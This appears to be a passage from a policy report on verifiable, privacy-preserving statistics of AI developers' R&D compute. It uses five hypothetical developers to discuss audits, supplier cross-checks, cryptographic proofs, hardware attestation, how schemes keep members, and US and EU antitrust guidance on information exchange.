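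Suppose A hides 20 units by labelling R&D jobs as work for customers. Its true customer compute is 30 units, so its records show 50. The auditor picks five chip-hours at random from that category and checks what the chips were doing. The chance that all five are genuine customer work is 0.6^5, or 8%, so a small sample usually exposes a lie this large. It is much less likely to catch a developer that understates its figure within the permitted margin of error. If all five developers understated their compute by 10%, the reported total would be 90 and no auditor could prove that anyone had lied.

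**Outside comparisons.** Evidence from suppliers can reveal jobs that an audit misses because they aren't in the records. A's 70 units of compute, including its work for customers, would need about 560,000 H100 chips at the utilisation assumed earlier. If A declares only 50 units and leaves the rest out of its records, about 160,000 chips are unaccounted for. At the power draw that Epoch AI's estimates imply, those chips would need more than 0.2 gigawatts, which would show up on an electricity bill.

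The missing chips are 29% of A's fleet, about the same as the margin of error in the best public estimates of a developer's capacity. An auditor would therefore need invoices and meter readings, not estimates based on chip supply. Chan and colleagues recommend that outside organisations use public sources to estimate how companies divide their compute. Such estimates could still help an auditor decide where to look.

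Cloud bills allow a more precise comparison. A says it rented 10 units from B, and B knows how many chip-hours it sold to A. The servers could compare the two hidden numbers and reveal only whether they match, so to misreport the figure, A would have to persuade a competitor to lie too. None of these comparisons would detect the mislabelled jobs in the previous example, because mislabelling a job doesn't change the chips, bills or electricity. An auditor therefore needs a sample of what the chips were doing as well as the suppliers' records.

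### What proofs and hardware can establish today

Range proofs and sums require little enough computation to use now, because a compute report contains only a few dozen numbers. Proving that a figure lies in a given range takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer, but proving where the figure came from is far harder.

*Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) presents ways to use zero-knowledge proofs for claims about a model's performance and fairness without revealing its parameters. A developer could commit to a model's parameters, run a test and prove that that model produced the reported score. This would rule out an invented score, but it wouldn't show how many other variants the developer had tested. To show that the committed model is the one it sells, the developer would also have to prove that customers' answers came from the same model.

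Proofs about large models take a lot of computation because they have to cover every step of the arithmetic. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo reported that their method, zkLLM, could prove one pass of text through a 13-billion-parameter model in less than 15 minutes. A's 40 units of compute represent tens of trillions of times as much arithmetic as that one pass. Even if proof systems became thousands of times faster, proving A's whole year of R&D would be impractical. Proofs of selected steps might be practical, but the developer would still have to show that the steps belonged to a real training run and that it hadn't left out other runs.

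Hardware attestation is much faster, and it already worked for a closed commercial model in the 2026 Gemini trial. A scheme could use it to run an agreed program that adds up the R&D jobs in A's computing logs and sends the servers a signed result, which A couldn't alter on the way.

A could still feed the program an incomplete log. To prevent this, each chip would have to record and sign its own work, which would require trustworthy counters on hundreds of thousands of chips, including older ones that may lack the necessary features. Someone would also have to know how many chips A has, because attestation can prove how much work a particular chip did but not that A has no other data centre. Even the most sophisticated scheme therefore needs the comparison with chip purchases.

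### Who joins a voluntary scheme

Even if every report is accurate, a voluntary scheme's total covers only the developers that joined. If A and B stay out, the scheme publishes 30 units, the same misleading figure that readers could have calculated when only C, D and E published. Strategic missingness then persists, because a developer can withhold its figure by not joining.

One departure can lead to others. When all five developers take part, A accounts for 40 of the 100 units. If A leaves, B accounts for half of the remaining 60 and may worry that it has become too visible. If B also leaves, C accounts for half of the remaining 30. If C follows, D and E can each subtract their own figure from the joint total to find the other's, so the scheme no longer keeps their figures private.

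**Mandates.** Of the arrangements here, only a legal duty brings in developers that don't want to join. It applies only within the lawmaker's jurisdiction, and statutory duties have so far covered individual models and incidents, not yearly R&D compute. Unwilling developers also have more reason to report false figures than volunteers do, so a mandate needs stronger checks than a voluntary scheme.

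Under a reciprocity rule, only developers that contribute figures see the results. D might join to learn its share of the industry. A probably has less to learn, since it already suspects that it is the largest, but its absence would distort the total the most. Reciprocity also keeps the results from the researchers and governments that wanted them. As a compromise, the scheme could publish the yearly total and give the breakdown by category only to members. But a developer could still submit a false figure just to gain access, so reciprocity makes checking more important.

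**A public list of participants.** If the scheme publishes "30 units from C, D and E", readers can see that A and B are missing and calculate bounds for the whole industry. Journalists and customers can also ask the missing companies why they didn't join. The list makes it slightly easier to work out one member's figure by subtraction, but in an industry with five large developers, members could hardly stay anonymous for long anyway. Every other arrangement needs the list too, because even a mandate may have exemptions and late reporters.

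When developers commit to the scheme matters as much as the list of members. If they decide each spring whether to report last year's figure, they can look at it first. If they sign up for three years in advance, they commit before knowing which figures will be embarrassing, and any later departure is public and has to be explained. A scheme should also publish how much of last year's total came from developers that have since left, provided enough left together to keep their individual figures hidden.

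### When every member has a veto

Under a unanimous-release rule, the scheme publishes a total only if every member contributes. This reassures C that its figure won't be published in a total with just one competitor's. It also gives every member a veto, even E, which supplies only 5% of the compute.

Accidents alone would make such a scheme unreliable. If each of five developers independently has a 95% chance of meeting the deadline, the chance that all of them do is 77%. At 90% each, it is 59%. Deliberate vetoes are worse because a developer is most likely to use one in a year when the total would attract attention, so the published series would have gaps in the years readers most wanted to know about.

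*Secure, Verifiable, and Scalable Multi-Client Data Sharing via Consensus-Based Privacy-Preserving Data Distribution* (Panth and Malla, 2026) describes a cryptographic protocol for unanimous release. Panth and Malla suggest using it for competitors' benchmarks, with a regulator or trade association as the coordinator. The coordinator collects the members' figures, disguises each one, adds them up, encrypts the result in one layer per member, and then goes offline. The members remove their layers in a fixed order, and after each step they compare a fingerprint of the result with one that the coordinator calculated in advance. If the fingerprints still don't match after a few retries, the protocol stops.

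In their tests, the calculations for 500 members took about 44 milliseconds, not counting the time to send messages, and the protocol detected all the tampering. For five AI developers, though, it has several weaknesses:

- The coordinator sees every raw figure, so the members have to trust it as much as they would trust an ordinary statistical office.
- Panth and Malla write that the protocol would stop a competitor from injecting false data to skew a benchmark. But the coordinator calculates the fingerprints from whatever the members supplied. If A supplied 20 at the start, every fingerprint would match.
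- The last member to remove its layer sees the unlocked result before anyone else and could refuse to post it. Panth and Malla acknowledge that a fixed order can give the last mover an advantage.
- The protocol unlocks the sum of the disguised figures. Because the coordinator multiplies each figure by a different random number, members can't calculate the industry total from that sum without a further step.

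They propose, as future work, a version that releases the result once a chosen number of members have contributed. No single member could then veto the result, but members would be somewhat uncertain about who else will be in the total.

A simpler solution is to move the veto earlier. Each developer can refuse to submit its shares before the deadline, but once all five have submitted them, any two of three outside servers can finish the calculation, so nobody can withdraw after guessing or seeing the answer. If one developer misses the deadline, the scheme could publish a total for the other four, provided that everyone accepted this rule in advance and a check shows that the smaller total is safe to publish. It would then never publish a five-member total for the same year.

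### The former US safety zone

Competition authorities worry about information exchanges because rivals can use them to coordinate. If the five developers secretly agreed to build fewer data centres, an accurate compute total would help them notice when one of them broke the agreement. Even without an agreement, a developer that learns its competitors are expanding slowly may decide it can slow down too.

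For many years, American companies had a fairly exact idea of which surveys were safe. In a policy statement on health care, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission promised not to challenge certain surveys of prices and pay "absent extraordinary circumstances". The conditions were:

- a third party, such as a government agency, university or trade association, managed the survey;
- the data were more than three months old;
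- at least five providers contributed to each published statistic, none accounted for more than 25% of it on a weighted basis, and recipients couldn't identify any provider's prices or pay.

The companies could also ask the Justice Department in advance, through its business review process. *Health Care Business Review* lists a typical approval from February 1994 for the New Jersey Hospital Association, which wanted to survey hospital wages. An independent third party would compile the results, publish only aggregates and use data at least three months old.

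The five invented developers would have failed these conditions because A accounts for 40% of the total and B for 30%, both above the 25% limit. To bring A down to 25%, other developers would have to contribute another 60 units. The group would have had exactly the minimum of five contributors, so if one had left, it would have failed that condition too.

A simple average of the developers' percentages, such as compute's share of their R&D spending, would come closer to meeting the 25% condition because each company has a weight of 20%. But equal weighting also makes the average a poor measure of the industry, so the figure that best meets the legal test may not be the best one statistically.

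The safety zone applied to health-care prices and pay, not compute, though companies in other industries borrowed its terms. The Justice Department withdrew its support on 3 February 2023, calling the policy too permissive and promising to judge cases individually. The Federal Trade Commission withdrew the statement on 14 July, according to Hogan Lovells' *FTC joins DOJ in rescinding health care antitrust policies*. The commission cited the statement's use in other industries as one reason, and added that it might be "overly permissive" about information sharing.

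Doha Mekki, then a senior official in the department's antitrust division, had argued that pricing algorithms and similar tools could make even aggregated data harmful to competition (Mondaq's *FTC joins DOJ in withdrawal of healthcare antitrust guidelines*). Her concern also applies to compute figures. A competitor can combine an aggregate total with its own figure and power-capacity estimates to learn more than the people who set a threshold in the 1990s would have expected.

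The withdrawal didn't make such surveys illegal. Even when the safety zone existed, the agencies judged exchanges outside it by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They also thought that public surveys that the providers hadn't initiated might raise no concerns, whereas exchanges of future prices very likely would. A government office that publishes last year's compute total is therefore less likely to raise concerns than a group that circulates next year's plans only among its members, which is another argument against pure reciprocity.

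### Current guidance in the United States and Europe

The United States currently has no general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The guidelines issued in 2000 included a safety zone for collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of the market (Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*). A scheme that covered most frontier developers would have far exceeded that limit. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on possible replacements, including guidance on data sharing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still in progress in July.

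The debate has since moved to AI, mainly because of proposals that developers should slow down together. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects officials' statements from September 2026. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any frontier laboratory with concerns.

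Woodward also referred to a 2014 policy statement in which the agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Compute statistics don't fit that precedent well. The statement covered technical details such as attack signatures, while a compute total is information about investment, and Mondaq treats discussions of training investment and model capabilities as closer to competitively sensitive. But a compute total can be historical and aggregated, and publishing it doesn't require anyone to agree on how fast to build.

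Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing statutes, including the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, would only partly protect an agreement to slow development. Organisers of a statistical scheme would be wise to keep it separate from any such agreement, because if the same companies used the total to monitor a joint slowdown, a court might treat the statistics as part of the slowdown.

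Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption but thought guidance would help. The chamber, a business lobby, asked them about coordinated slowdowns, not statistics. Several suggested asking the Justice Department for a business-review letter, which would also suit a compute scheme. One wanted prompt answers, which the health-care statement had promised within 90 days of receiving all the necessary information.

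In a favourable letter, the department would state how it intends to treat the scheme, but state authorities or private companies could still sue. The request should describe what each member could work out from the total, since that matters more to competition than how the total is calculated.

The main EU rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. Under the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, genuinely aggregated information is much less likely to cause problems than figures that let competitors identify one another. Old information is generally safer than new, and exchanges are riskier in a market with few firms. The guidelines set no equivalent of the American 25% limit, so the people running a scheme have to assess its market themselves.

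In 1992 the Commission prohibited an exchange that showed tractor suppliers in the United Kingdom their competitors' detailed sales figures. Four firms had about 80% of that market. AI developers would report a total instead of individual sales, but the difficulty is that their industry is similarly concentrated.

The EU authorities don't appear to have issued guidance on confidential compute statistics. In late 2026, Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that the EU's top competition enforcer had raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. At the same time, a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The organisers of a compute scheme could give enforcers a proposal that fixes the members, the age of the data and the rules for publication.
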